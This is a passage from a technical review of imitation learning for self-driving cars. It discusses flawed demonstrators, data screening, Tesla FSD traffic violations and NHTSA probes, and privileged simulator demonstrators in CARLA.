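They also compared MEGA-DAgger with other training methods on two tracks. Behaviour cloning and ordinary DAgger did worst. MEGA-DAgger beat human-gated DAgger by about 45% on both measures, and human-gated DAgger with the filter by about 15%. These seem to be percentage points, as in the comparison with the demonstrators. Most of the gain therefore came from filtering. The remaining 15% could come from the conflict rule, from the variety of five demonstrators, or from both, because the two human-gated learners had only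 one demonstrator each.

Performance peaked at around 300 training runs and then declined, although training continued to 1,000. Sun and colleagues conjecture that an accumulation of bad data caused the decline. A constant share of bad labels would not obviously have this effect, so something else may have contributed. As the learner improves, the demonstrator may take over only in harder situations, where its own faults do more damage. The conflict rule could also worsen performance over time, since one bad action with a high score spreads to every similar scan, and a larger data set contains more such actions. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. The decline means that someone has to decide when to stop training, and it is unclear which saved policy produced the figures in the table.

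The final version added a physical test, in which a one-tenth-scale car running the learned policy overtook a slower car on a straight. Its recorded paths resembled those from the simulator. Sun and colleagues do not report the number of attempts or the crash rate, so the test shows that safe overtakes occurred but not how reliably the car could make them.

The kind of fault tested is the main reason for caution in applying these results to road driving. Sun and colleagues motivate the work with human error, citing Pennsylvania's 323 reportable crashes a day in 2021 and attributing 85% to 90% of them to drivers. But human drivers seldom steer the opposite way from what they intend. They misjudge gaps, look away or follow too closely, and these mistakes are harder to detect from the distance to the nearest obstacle. Drivers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and choosing among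 demonstrators cannot fix mistakes they share.

### Crashes with a sound demonstrator

Some of the learner's crashes would probably have happened even with faultless demonstrators. The filter experiment doesn't measure this directly, since P(U) never goes below 0.1. The 2022 racing benchmark gives a rough idea, because it used the same kind of network in the same simulator with a demonstrator that completed its laps.

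In that benchmark, Sun and colleagues used a pure-pursuit program as the demonstrator and had the car drive alone. Each of the four imitation methods received 20,000 labelled samples. For the two methods with takeovers, the threshold was a difference of 1 in speed or 0.1 in steering angle. The benchmark reports distance travelled and completed laps but not collision rates.

Even with a faultless demonstrator, none of the four learners finished a lap at the demonstrator's normal speed on a track they had not seen in training. Behaviour cloning covered 7.84 metres before failing, DAgger 8.90, human-gated DAgger 12.34 and expert intervention learning 15.89.

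Sun and colleagues then took four imitation policies trained on 3,000 samples and trained them further with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. This training lasted 20,000 steps and included a penalty for crashing. Three of the four policies completed a lap of the unseen track, covering 150 to 156 metres. Reinforcement learning from a random start reached only 12.69 metres, so the demonstrations were useful but not enough on their own. On the physical car, the only policy to complete a lap had started from human-gated DAgger and was then trained with reinforcement learning.

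The benchmark and MEGA-DAgger differ in their tasks and measures, so their failure rates are not directly comparable. But together they suggest that cleaning the demonstrations removes only part of the risk.

### Demonstrators with faults of their own

Later racing studies support this with faults that were not introduced deliberately. In *End2Race*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained F1TENTH cars to overtake. Their demonstrator was a planner that generates several short candidate paths and chooses one by speed and clearance. It considers obstacles ahead but not a moving car alongside, so it sometimes returns to the centre of the track too early and hits the opponent's side. Of 720 recorded eight-second runs, 620 ended in an overtake, 23 in following and 77 in a collision. Most failures came when the opponent was nearly as fast as the demonstrator, because the two cars then spend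 longer side by side.

Qiao and colleagues left the 77 collisions out of the training data and trained a clone on the rest. The clone still collided more often than the planner, in 17.2% of runs compared with 10.7% on the training track, and in 18.5% to 23.3% compared with 7.2% to 12.8% on three new tracks. It was also more cautious, overtaking less than the planner did. Qiao and colleagues attribute the difference to covariate shift.

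Deleting crashed runs may also have left some of the planner's fault in the data. The remaining 643 runs come from the same flawed planner, which may sometimes have cut back too early without crashing because the opponent was slow. A filter that reacts to closeness, like MEGA-DAgger's, could catch those near misses, but nobody has tried it on these recordings. Choosing the best action from several demonstrators would not help if they all ran this planner. Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty eventually reduced the collision rate on the training track to 1.9%.

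One way to estimate how much of the danger comes from the labels is to correct every label and train again. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, did this in a simulation of a single car on an L-shaped track. Their demonstrator, an optimizing controller, broke the limits on track position or heading in 31 of 120 runs (26%). It never broke them when a safety filter corrected its actions. They trained one set of policies on the original demonstrator and another on the corrected one, using DAgger to collect the data for both.

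A violation here means leaving the permitted part of the track or pointing more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction, so the rates are not comparable with collision rates in overtaking. Policies trained on the original demonstrator committed violations in 55 of 360 runs (15%), compared with 24 of 360 (7%) for those trained on the corrected demonstrator. Safe labels thus reduced violations by more than half but added about 0.05 seconds to a lap of just over 5 seconds. The remaining violations must have arisen during learning, because the corrected demonstrator committed none.

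The policies trained on the original demonstrator also broke the limits less often than the demonstrator did. MEGA-DAgger's policies improved on their demonstrators too, but their training used a data filter and a conflict rule, and this training used neither. Imperfect copying can evidently make a fault milder as well as add new ones. The training was not designed to produce that improvement, and in Qiao and colleagues' experiment the copying errors made matters worse.

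### Learning which demonstrator to trust

MEGA-DAgger's hand-written score is a weak point, and Sun and colleagues suggested that future work learn confidence scores automatically. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) later developed such a method in *Imitating the Imperfect*. It needs neither a barrier function nor a measure of speed. They define a demonstrator's expertise as the probability that a given one of its recorded actions came from the best policy. Neither the expertise nor the quality of individual actions is known at the start.

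The method trains a classifier to estimate which demonstrator produced each recorded action. Suppose demonstrator A acts well 90% of the time and demonstrator B 10% of the time, and both supply equal amounts of data. A good action then has a 0.9 probability of coming from A, and a bad action has a 0.1 probability, so the estimated probability that A acted can serve as a score for how good the action was. The method uses these scores to re-estimate each demonstrator's expertise, improves the scores with the new estimates, and repeats. Someone must label at least one action as good or bad, because the data alone cannot show which of the two groups of actions is the good one. Finally, the learner practises in the environment with the scores as its reward.

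On simulated control tasks that did not involve driving, this approach performed about as well as methods trained only on the optimal part of the data, even when every demonstrator's expertise was between 5% and 15%.

Pan and colleagues' method might do less well on the MEGA-DAgger demonstrators. Its classifier can only learn from demonstrators who differ in how often they act well, and all five racing demonstrators had the same P(U). Pan and colleagues also assume that demonstrators share one kind of bad behaviour and differ only in how often they show it, but the racing demonstrators tended to crash in different places. Unequal skill is a more plausible assumption on real roads, but the classifier would still give a high score to a mistake that the best drivers also make.

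## Unsafe acts in human road data and how they are screened out

In most of the racing experiments, the researchers knew their demonstrators' faults because they had introduced them. Ordinary drivers' faults are unknown in advance, and any estimate of how often these drivers act unsafely depends heavily on how "unsafe" is defined.

There seems to be no accepted rate of unsafe driving for the public datasets on which researchers train planners. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports a remark by Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's driver-assistance software, that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. *FeaXDrive2* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked human driving in 2,147 recorded scenes for collisions and near collisions and rejected 25 of the drives, or 1.2%, though some may have been rejected for slow progress rather than danger.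 The first figure counts a breach that is usually harmless, and the second comes from scenes that the researchers picked because a trained planner had failed there, so neither is a general rate of unsafe driving.

Whether close following counts as unsafe depends on the test used. Headway is the gap to the car in front divided by the follower's own speed, while time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If two cars travel 15 metres apart at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the headway is half a second, a quarter of the two seconds that learner drivers are commonly taught to keep. But the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite. If the car in front then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, they collide three seconds after the first car began to brake. Only the headway test would mark the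 driving before the braking as unsafe.

### Stop signs, from a programmed roll to a learned one

Tesla's cars were rolling through stop signs before the company presented its software as having learned to drive from people. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to FSD Beta, a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the owner had to switch the function on, and it worked only at all-way stops where every road had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to be moving below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), have enough visibility, and have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

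After two meetings with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function through a software update. The company knew of no related collisions or injuries. Engineers had designed this behaviour and specified the conditions for it, so a car can share a common human driving habit without having learned it from human drivers.

Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of the software in a live stream in August 2023. According to Kothari, Musk said that the previous version contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that the new one had almost none. Version 12 had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, because it was trained on video from Tesla cars to mimic human drivers. At one junction in the demonstration, the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without halting. At another, Musk intervened when it almost went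 through a red light.

Elluswamy made the 0.5% remark during this drive, citing data that Tesla had analysed. It is unclear from Kothari's paraphrase whether the figure is the share of drivers who always stop or the share of approaches that end in a full stop. If every driver stopped fully at one sign in 200, the share of approaches would be 0.5%, but the share of drivers who always stop would be close to zero. The result also depends on how slow a car must be to count as stopped, which Kothari does not give. The figure is best taken as a developer's rough statement that full stops were rare in its data.

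According to Kothari's paraphrase, Musk added that Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. This suggests that Tesla did not expect ordinary recordings to teach a lawful stop. It is plausible that the roll in the demonstration was learned, but Musk's remark does not establish this.

### Red lights, wrong lanes and school zones

NHTSA later began investigating more dangerous acts. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) describes investigation PE25012, which opened on 7 October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million Tesla vehicles. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Tesla classes the software as driver assistance that a fully attentive person must supervise, so NHTSA is focusing on whether that person has enough time to respond when the car does something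 unexpected.

Running red lights was one of the two most common types of violation. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report about cars that failed to stop fully or to remain stopped at a red light, or that misread the signal. In six further reports, the car entered the junction on red and crashed, and four of those crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there.

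In the other common type, cars entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. NHTSA had 22 reports of this kind, and another 11 of cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane marked for through traffic. Some reports described more than one violation, so these counts overlap.

By 3 December the total had reached 80: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports that manufacturers must file and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) contained 11 requests to Tesla about the system's design, testing and warnings, and the causes of the incidents. None of them mentions training data, though an honest account of the causes might have to. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 February for all but the first request. Tesla still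 had 8,313 records to check by hand and expected to get through only about ten incidents a week for the most detailed questions.

The investigation, PE25012, appears to be still open. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) mentions a series of meetings between NHTSA and Tesla over the violations. It also reports that NHTSA moved a Full Self-Driving inquiry to a more advanced stage in March 2026, a step that often precedes a recall. NHTSA's record of the upgrade shows that this inquiry is about how the system copes with reduced visibility, and Electrek, a news site covering electric vehicles, listed PE25012 as a separate inquiry at the time. PE25012 does not seem to have been upgraded since.

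A newer file on speeding near schools, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), records a petition, received on 23 September 2026, to investigate Tesla's driverless Robotaxis. NHTSA counts four incidents and no crashes in a fleet it estimates at 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner's evidence is three videos. Lambert (2026) notes in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that this is not yet an investigation. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

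These records do not attribute the violations to imitation, which would explain some of them better than others. People often speed and roll through stop signs, so a system trained on their driving could learn both habits. Very few people wait at a red light and then drive into cross traffic, or turn into an oncoming lane, so a more likely cause of those acts seems to be a misread signal or lane marking, or a learned shortcut such as moving off when the neighbouring cars do. The same doubt applies to individual crashes. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal collision in New Jersey in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but that alone does not show whether the car failed to detect the sign or had learned not to stop.

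Vehicle logs could distinguish between some of these explanations. If the software classified a red light as green, the fault lay in perception, but if it recognized the red light and planned to go anyway, the planner is suspect. In its December letter, NHTSA requested this information for every crash. To trace a fault to the training data, Tesla would have to count how often the recorded drivers did the same thing in similar places, then retrain the system without those examples and compare the two versions. If violations then fell clearly, with everything else unchanged, that would be good evidence of imitation. A match between human and machine behaviour alone would be much weaker evidence, since the 2020 software rolled through stop signs by design.

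### Screening a set of recordings

Developers can try to remove unsafe acts before training. A typical screen works as follows:

1. A program reconstructs each recorded scene, including the road edges and the other road users, and replays the driver's path through it.
2. It scores the path for collisions, departures from the drivable area and time to collision.
3. Recordings that fail are dropped or given less weight in the training loss.
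4. Recordings of rare but correct driving get more weight, or the developer collects or simulates more of them.

The weights enter the behaviour-cloning loss directly:

L(θ) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ‖aⱼ − f(sⱼ, θ)‖² / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of the j-th recorded pair. A weight of 0 deletes the pair, and a weight of 10 has the same effect as including ten copies of it.

FeaXDrive2 uses a variant that starts from the learner's failures. The system plans a four-second path from three forward-facing cameras. Leng and colleagues first trained a base planner to imitate human paths from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded road data, and then scored its plans in the 85,109 training scenes. Where a plan caused a collision or came too close to one, they used the human path from the same scene as a training example only if it involved no contact, stayed on the drivable area and passed the time-to-collision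 test. The human path also had to make at least half as much progress as the planner's path, which excludes paths that are safe only because the car stands still.

These checks rejected the human path in 13 of the 382 collision scenes and 12 of the 1,765 near-collision scenes. Leng and colleagues also excluded 2,406 scenes for other reasons, mostly because the planner had failed in ways that fitted neither group. The remaining 82,678 scenes went into a second round of training:

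| Base planner's result | Scenes | Path to copy in the second round | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 369 | Human driver's | 25% |
| Near collision | 1,753 | Human driver's | 15% |
| Safe, but with little room to spare | 8,673 | Base planner's | 25% |
| Safe | 71,883 | Base planner's | 35% |

Each collision scene was therefore about 139 times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary safe one. Over the full 4,000 training steps, the planner would train on each collision scene about 87 times, while more than a third of the ordinary scenes would never be drawn.

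In 2,122 of the 2,147 scenes where the planner failed the test, the human driver passed it, so the planner had not copied its failure from the driver in that scene. Most of these failures look like learning errors rather than faults inherited from human drivers. But the test favors the human because the traffic is replayed, and it covers collisions and road edges, not the full range of traffic rules. Nobody checked the human paths in the roughly 80,000 scenes where the base planner was safe, and the base planner had already trained on them.

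On 12,146 test scenes, the second round of training reduced at-fault collisions from 181 to 136. Adding a component that looks up image details around the car's planned position cut the number to 123, and a final round of training that also adjusted the vision-language model cut it to 115. The full system caused collisions in 0.9% of scenes, compared with 1.5% for the base planner.

Leng and colleagues did not train a version with the 25 rejected paths left in, so the effect of the screen is unknown, though it was probably small because so few paths were removed. The checked human examples seem to matter. When the researchers stopped comparing the planner's finished path with the human one in high-risk scenes, the version with the image component caused 163 collisions instead of 123.

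Concentrating on failures can also cause new collisions. When Leng and colleagues relaxed the requirement to stay close to the base planner's behaviour in safe scenes, total collisions fell further, to 113. But 26 of them were in scenes that the base planner had handled without an at-fault collision, compared with 3 under the full requirement.

### When the correct act is rare

The screen in FeaXDrive2 had plenty of good human driving to draw from. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, has published an objection to end-to-end imitation that concerns cases where correct driving is rare. A system trained to predict what drivers usually do will favour a common but wrong act over a rare but correct one.

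To illustrate with Elluswamy's figure, suppose that one approach in 200 ends in a full stop and that in the other 199 the car crosses the line at 2 metres per second. A policy trained with squared error crosses at 1.99 metres per second. A policy that always picks the most common act rolls through every time, and one that samples from the recorded acts stops once in 200 approaches. Neither more data of the same kind nor a majority vote among drivers who share the habit changes these results.

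Developers of end-to-end systems can reply that behaviors don't have to appear in training as often as they do in the recordings. Tesla's special training for stop signs is an example, although Musk was not answering Mobileye. He also said in the demonstration that data quality was very important and that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving.

In the illustration, this reply works only if the correction is large. Giving each full stop a weight of 199 makes the two acts equally influential, but the squared-error policy still rolls across the line at 1 metre per second. Reducing that speed to 0.1 metres per second requires a weight of about 3,800. A policy that picks the most common act switches to full stops once the weight exceeds 199. Deleting the rolling stops is simpler, and a million recorded approaches would still leave 5,000 full stops to learn from.

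The reply is convincing for stop signs, where a program can find the correct examples by looking for a speed of zero. It is less convincing for decisions that require judgement, such as how far to edge forward at a junction with a blocked view. Someone has to decide what correct driving looks like there and then find enough examples of it. Tesla therefore still needs some of the rules it removed from its driving code, but now for choosing data.

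### Copying drivers nobody has vetted

Some developers also train their systems on the driving of other vehicles that a recording car observes. This greatly increases the supply of demonstrations, but the developers know nothing about the drivers. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025) tried this in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, using an existing planner, PLUTO, and nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of driving in four cities.

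Their program keeps a vehicle only if it stays visible, within 50 metres of the recording car and on the drivable area for the whole scene. It then favours vehicles that turn a lot. Each vehicle gets a score h, the sum of its heading changes in radians, and the program selects it with a probability proportional to exp(h/τ). The constant τ controls how strong the preference is. With τ = 0.5, a car that makes one 90-degree turn is about 23 times as likely to be selected as one that drives straight. The program then redraws the scene from the selected car's position, as if that car had recorded it.

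The selection includes no safety test. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of these drivers may behave unsafely, and leave screening for future work. The selection's preference for turning could make the problem worse, since a swerve also raises h. They regard abrupt lane changes and near-collision evasions as valuable examples, which is reasonable for the evasion itself but not for whatever made it necessary.

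Adding these drivers nevertheless improved the results in most settings. The nuPlan test gives a score out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. With 10,000 training scenes, the score rose from 83.9 to 91.3 when each scene contributed up to one extra driver, which is about the original planner's score with 100,000 scenes. With 100,000 scenes, it rose from 91.2 to 93.8. The test set has only 20 difficult scenes for each of 14 types of situation, so a gain of 2.5 points corresponds to roughly seven scenes. With 1,000 training scenes, one extra driver made almost no difference at τ = 0.5, and choosing the driver at random lowered the score from 83.0 to 76.3.

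These scores don't show that the added drivers were safe. PLUTO generates several paths and uses hand-written checks, including time to collision, to help choose among them, so the checks could filter out a bad habit before it affected the score. Sonmez and colleagues describe a scene in which another car merges from the right. The original planner hesitates and collides, while the new one goes first and avoids the crash. Going first could reflect better judgement or pushiness that happened to work. To find out what the unknown drivers contributed, someone would have to train the same planner on screened and unscreened neighbours and compare the results.

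Vehicle size adds a difficulty, because a path that is safe for one car may not be safe for another. Leng and colleagues replayed their base planner's paths with different car bodies. A 4.3-metre body touched something in 1.0% of scenes, a 5.2-metre body in 1.6% and a 6.7-metre body in 3.0%. A large vehicle that copies the paths of small ones could therefore leave too little clearance.

### What screening misses

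A driver who follows another car half a second behind passes every test in the screen described above if the car in front doesn't brake. So does a driver who passes a parked van at full speed if no child steps out from behind it. These recordings show no contact and no alarmingly short time to collision, and most similar drives also end well. A screen that scores only what happened misses the risk in them. To catch it, a developer would have to replay the scene with changes, such as the car in front braking suddenly, and check whether the recorded driver could still have responded safely.

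Stricter thresholds catch more near misses, but they also remove skilful driving in tight spaces. Leng and colleagues found 3,596 training scenes in which their base planner came within half a metre of an obstacle and still passed all the safety tests, more than the number of scenes with a collision or near collision. If the same is true of human drivers, deleting every pass closer than half a metre would remove many of the examples that teach a car to get through a narrow gap.

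A screen can also discard too much of an unsafe recording. Suppose a driver looks away, brakes late and stops just short of the car in front. The late braking is a bad example, but the hard braking that follows is the right response to a dangerous state, and ordinary driving contains very few examples of it. Deleting the whole recording removes both. The learner may still reach that state through its own errors, like the cloned planner that ran into the back of a slowing car, and it will then have even fewer examples of how to respond.

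A more careful screen would delete only the actions that led into danger and keep the recovery. This requires identifying when the mistake began, which is hard even on a racetrack, where Sun and colleagues settled for a fixed cut of 70 steps. On the road, the mistake may be a glance at a phone that the recording does not show. Developers can instead keep the failed recordings and train on them as examples of what to avoid, or add recoveries from a simulator, as Qu and colleagues did.

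## Machine demonstrators and what the learner cannot see

In a simulator, a program can demonstrate in place of a person, as the lane switcher did in the racing experiments. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues note in *LEAD* (2025) that recording people in simulation is expensive. People also struggle to supply the right actions while a DAgger learner drives. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues point out in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) that a program can supply them for any situation the learner reaches.

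The program also reads the simulator's internal data, which give the exact position and speed of every road user, including those out of sight. A demonstrator that uses such data is called privileged. The learner must copy its driving using only camera images or laser measurements, an approach known as "learning by cheating".

PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written rules, is a common choice in CARLA. As Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, it repeats these steps as it drives:

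1. It follows a dense path computed from the town's map, shifted sideways where a known obstacle blocks the lane.
2. It predicts where the other road users will be over the next two seconds, assuming that each keeps its current steering, throttle and brake.
3. It proposes a speed based on the gap to the vehicle ahead.
4. It simulates its own car at that speed and checks whether the car's outline would overlap anyone else's.
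5. If it finds an overlap, it sets the target speed to zero.

Darkness and rain do not affect this calculation. *DriveLM* (2023) attributes the variation in PDM-Lite's results to the randomly generated traffic, not the weather.

### How often the demonstrators fail

CARLA benchmarks usually report a driving score instead of a collision rate. A route's score is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the factors as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle therefore scores 60. The success rate is stricter and counts only routes completed without an infraction.

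PDM-Lite scores 97.0 on Bench2Drive with a success rate of 92.3%. It fails about 17 of the 220 routes, and collisions can have occurred only on those. It loses an average of about 39 points per failed route, close to the penalty for hitting one vehicle, though other mixtures of infractions could give the same average. The failure rate is a poor measure of ordinary driving because the routes are only about 150 metres long and each contains a staged hazard. Zimmerlin and colleagues measured a driving score of only 40.2 for PDM-Lite on 20 routes that averaged 12.4 kilometres and had around 100 hazards each. The average penalty factor on those routes was 0.44, which lies between the factor for one vehicle collision and the factor for two.

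Zhang and colleagues tested Roach, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a busy simulated town. It hit 0.11 pedestrians and 0.04 vehicles per kilometre, or one road user about every seven kilometres. CARLA's built-in Autopilot hit no pedestrians and 0.18 vehicles per kilometre. Autopilot also ran 1.93 red lights per kilometre, often because it waited too long at a junction and missed the green light, while Roach ran 0.16.

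Not all developers remove the failed runs. When Roach collided or broke a traffic rule while recording demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues ended the recording and deleted its last 30 seconds. Roach tends to collide after right turns, because the obstacle detector used in its training covered a sector of only about 40 degrees and missed road users on the right. As with Qiao and colleagues' racing planner, deleting the crashes does not remove the habit behind them from runs that ended safely.

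*CAPS* (2025) reports that no single demonstrator consistently handles every scenario in CARLA's newer test suite. The researchers filtered out failing scenarios and added manually executed runs that had all scored 100%. Zimmerlin and colleagues discarded 49% of the frames in their PDM-Lite data, but their filter removes repetitive frames, where the target speed and path barely change, and does not test for failure.

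Errors in the recorded labels add to the demonstrator's own mistakes. Bench2Drive's official training set contains over 13,000 recordings of Think2Drive, another demonstrator trained by reinforcement learning. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found unlabelled parked cars in all but two towns and misplaced outlines around many pedestrians. Such faults are hard to repair because Think2Drive's code is not public, and the researchers recorded new data with PDM-Lite.

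### Safe only with the extra knowledge

A learner can crash by copying a demonstrator that never does, if the demonstrator has information the learner lacks. Suppose a parked van hides part of the pavement, and the demonstrator passes it at 10 metres per second because its data show that nobody is behind the van. The learner copies the speed without having that data. Later, a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of the learner's car. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car travels 5 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres to stop, or 13.3 metres in all. It hits the pedestrian after 3 metres of braking, still moving at 8 metres per second. It could have stopped in time only if it had approached at about 7.2 metres per second or less.

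The recordings may include vans with someone behind them, where the demonstrator slows down, but the learner's camera shows the same view whether or not anyone is there. If one van in 100 hides a pedestrian, and the demonstrator then slows to 4 metres per second, a learner trained with squared error passes every van at 9.94 metres per second. As with the rolling stops, more recordings would not change that average, and neither DAgger nor a screen for near misses would correct it. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) tests a controller designed for hidden hazards in a similar CARLA scene, where pedestrians emerge from behind a parked truck at random times.

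Privileged data can also make the demonstrator brake before the learner can see why. By default, PDM-Lite slows for a pedestrian who is about to enter its path, even if a parked vehicle still hides them. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, stopping about 4 metres from the pedestrian, who was by then visible. Learners trained on the adjusted driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, though the demonstrator itself hit them as often as before. The learners probably improved because they could now connect the braking with a visible person.

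In one crash at night, the learner's headlights revealed a pedestrian only a few frames before impact. The demonstrator, PDM-Lite, would have slowed before that point, so the learner probably had no training examples of this situation, a problem known as covariate shift.

### Limiting the demonstrator to what the learner can see

Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt PDM-Lite as LEAD to address this problem. LEAD ignores moving road users outside the learner's camera view, allowing for their size, the weather and the time of day, and responds only to traffic lights visible to the camera. The learner does not receive the speed limit, so LEAD drives no faster than the typical speed of nearby traffic, even where the limit is higher.

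Other changes address differences in precision. PDM-Lite uses exact speeds to drive through gaps with almost no margin, but the learner must estimate those speeds from its sensors. LEAD brakes for visible hazards nearby even when the predicted paths do not cross, and it slows down at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.

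To test these changes, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same network separately on equal amounts of PDM-Lite and LEAD driving. Switching from PDM-Lite to LEAD raised the learner's driving score, averaged over three training runs, from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 kilometres each, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. LEAD scores about the same as PDM-Lite on both benchmarks, so the learner's gain did not come from a demonstrator with a higher score.

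Hiding information from the demonstrator would not fix the blind gap by itself. A program that ignores everyone it cannot see would pass the van at 10 metres per second whether or not somebody was behind it. It would sometimes hit people who step out, so the fault would at least appear in its crash record. To teach the learner caution, the demonstrator has to slow down for people who might be there. LEAD does this for darkness and rain, but Nguyen and colleagues describe no general rule for blind gaps.

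The learner also lacked information about the route. PDM-Lite follows a detailed path, but the learner received a single target point. If that point lay in the next lane, the learner steered hard towards it and ignored obstacles on the way. Giving the network three points and feeding them in at an earlier stage raised its scores to 42.1 and 89.3. With more data, more sensors and a larger network it reached 62 and 95.2, but its success rate on Bench2Drive was still ten percentage points below LEAD's. In a town excluded from training, it scored 3.5, while PDM-Lite scored 36.3.

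Another way to close the gap between learner and demonstrator is to give the learner the simulator's exact data. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) did this with five learned planners, and the best, PLUTO, scored only 64.7 on Bench2Drive. PLUTO still scored 61.4 when features learned from camera images replaced its exact inputs. Two camera-based systems, SimLingo and HiP-AD, score above 85. Missing information therefore explains only part of the gap, though the comparison with SimLingo and HiP-AD is loose because they differ from PLUTO in design and training data.

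### Taking over while a crash is still avoidable

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) analysed 68 SimLingo failures in *RoG-DAgger* and found that collisions caused 53 of them. Their method works like human-gated DAgger in simulation, but a privileged program takes over instead of a person.

Taking over too late produces a poor demonstration. At 10 metres per second, with the same braking as before, a car needs 8.3 metres to stop. If the demonstrator takes control 6 metres from a stationary truck and brakes fully, the car still hits the truck at about 5.3 metres per second. The learner then trains on a recording of braking that slows the car but doesn't prevent the crash.

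PDM-Lite is especially prone to this because it responds to a predicted collision with another road user mainly by braking along its fixed path, without checking whether braking will be enough. Zhong and colleagues used it to generate a plan at each moment before SimLingo's collisions, then simulated the outcome. In the final second, 45% of its plans still led to a predicted collision.

They therefore built a new demonstrator, RoG-Expert, which can also steer around the danger and plans only for road users within SimLingo's view. It decides when to take over as follows:

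1. When PDM-Lite's collision check calls for an emergency stop, the system simulates full braking on the current path. If that avoids the collision, SimLingo keeps control.
2. If braking is not enough, the system tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 0.2 metres, up to 3 metres, and rejects any that leave the permitted lanes. At junctions it also tries driving on at a quarter or half of the current speed.
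3. If one of these plans works and the predicted collision is less than a second away, RoG-Expert takes over. Between 1 and 1.5 seconds, it takes over only if a plan works in two of four consecutive frames.
4. If no plan works and less than a second remains, the car brakes fully.

The simulation assumes that other road users do not react, so "solvable" is an estimate. When there was a workable plan at takeover, the car still hit the road user concerned within two seconds in 11.1% of cases. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised this to 28.0%, while taking over earlier brought no clear benefit. The test also sometimes misses a way to avoid a collision. When it found no workable plan, the car hit that road user in only 17.1% of cases. Zhong and colleagues left takeovers that ended in a collision out of the training data.

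In a separate run, the researchers let SimLingo drive until it committed an infraction. They then labelled the two seconds beforehand with the plan RoG-Expert would have chosen, unless the other party to the collision was outside SimLingo's view. Unlike methods that stage failures deliberately, this one used failures from SimLingo's own driving.

After this training, the driving score on Bench2Drive rose from the original SimLingo's 85.1 to 90.1, and the success rate rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. On Longest6 v2, the score rose from 22 to 45. In unfamiliar scenarios from the Fail2Drive benchmark, the success rate rose from 55% to 63%.

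The timing of takeovers seems to have mattered more than matching the expert's field of view to the learner's. The success rate on Bench2Drive fell by 7.7 percentage points without the takeovers based on solvability, but by only 1.5 points with an equally small dataset that included both kinds of takeover. It fell by 2.9 points when RoG-Expert's view was not restricted. Each variant was trained only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

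### Covering more of the road

Kieto's CARLA study examines how the coverage of the demonstrations affects the learner's driving. The final training set came from a program that visited each possible starting point, listed the turns available at the next junction, and had the Autopilot drive for 30 seconds. The program kept a recording only if the car made a turn that was still needed. The car started up to 0.25 metres off to the side and up to 3 degrees off in heading, so the data included some small corrections.

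This produced 448 recordings, or about 3.3 hours of driving. The recordings were balanced across turns, but the training samples were not, because the car spent most of each recording driving to and from the junction. Straight driving made up 89.5% of the samples, left turns 5.9% and right turns 4.7%. The learner's error on right turns was nearly twice its error on straight roads. Kieto still saw the learner drive in a town that was not in the training data, and return to the road after drifting much further than any recorded car had.

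These observations are weak evidence that coverage was responsible. Kieto did not log the runs as a benchmark or train otherwise identical policies on different amounts of coverage. The learner also kept some privileged information while driving, since it received lane positions computed from the car's exact location, and markers showing those positions appeared in the camera images. The study therefore cannot show how well broad coverage would make up for information the learner lacks.

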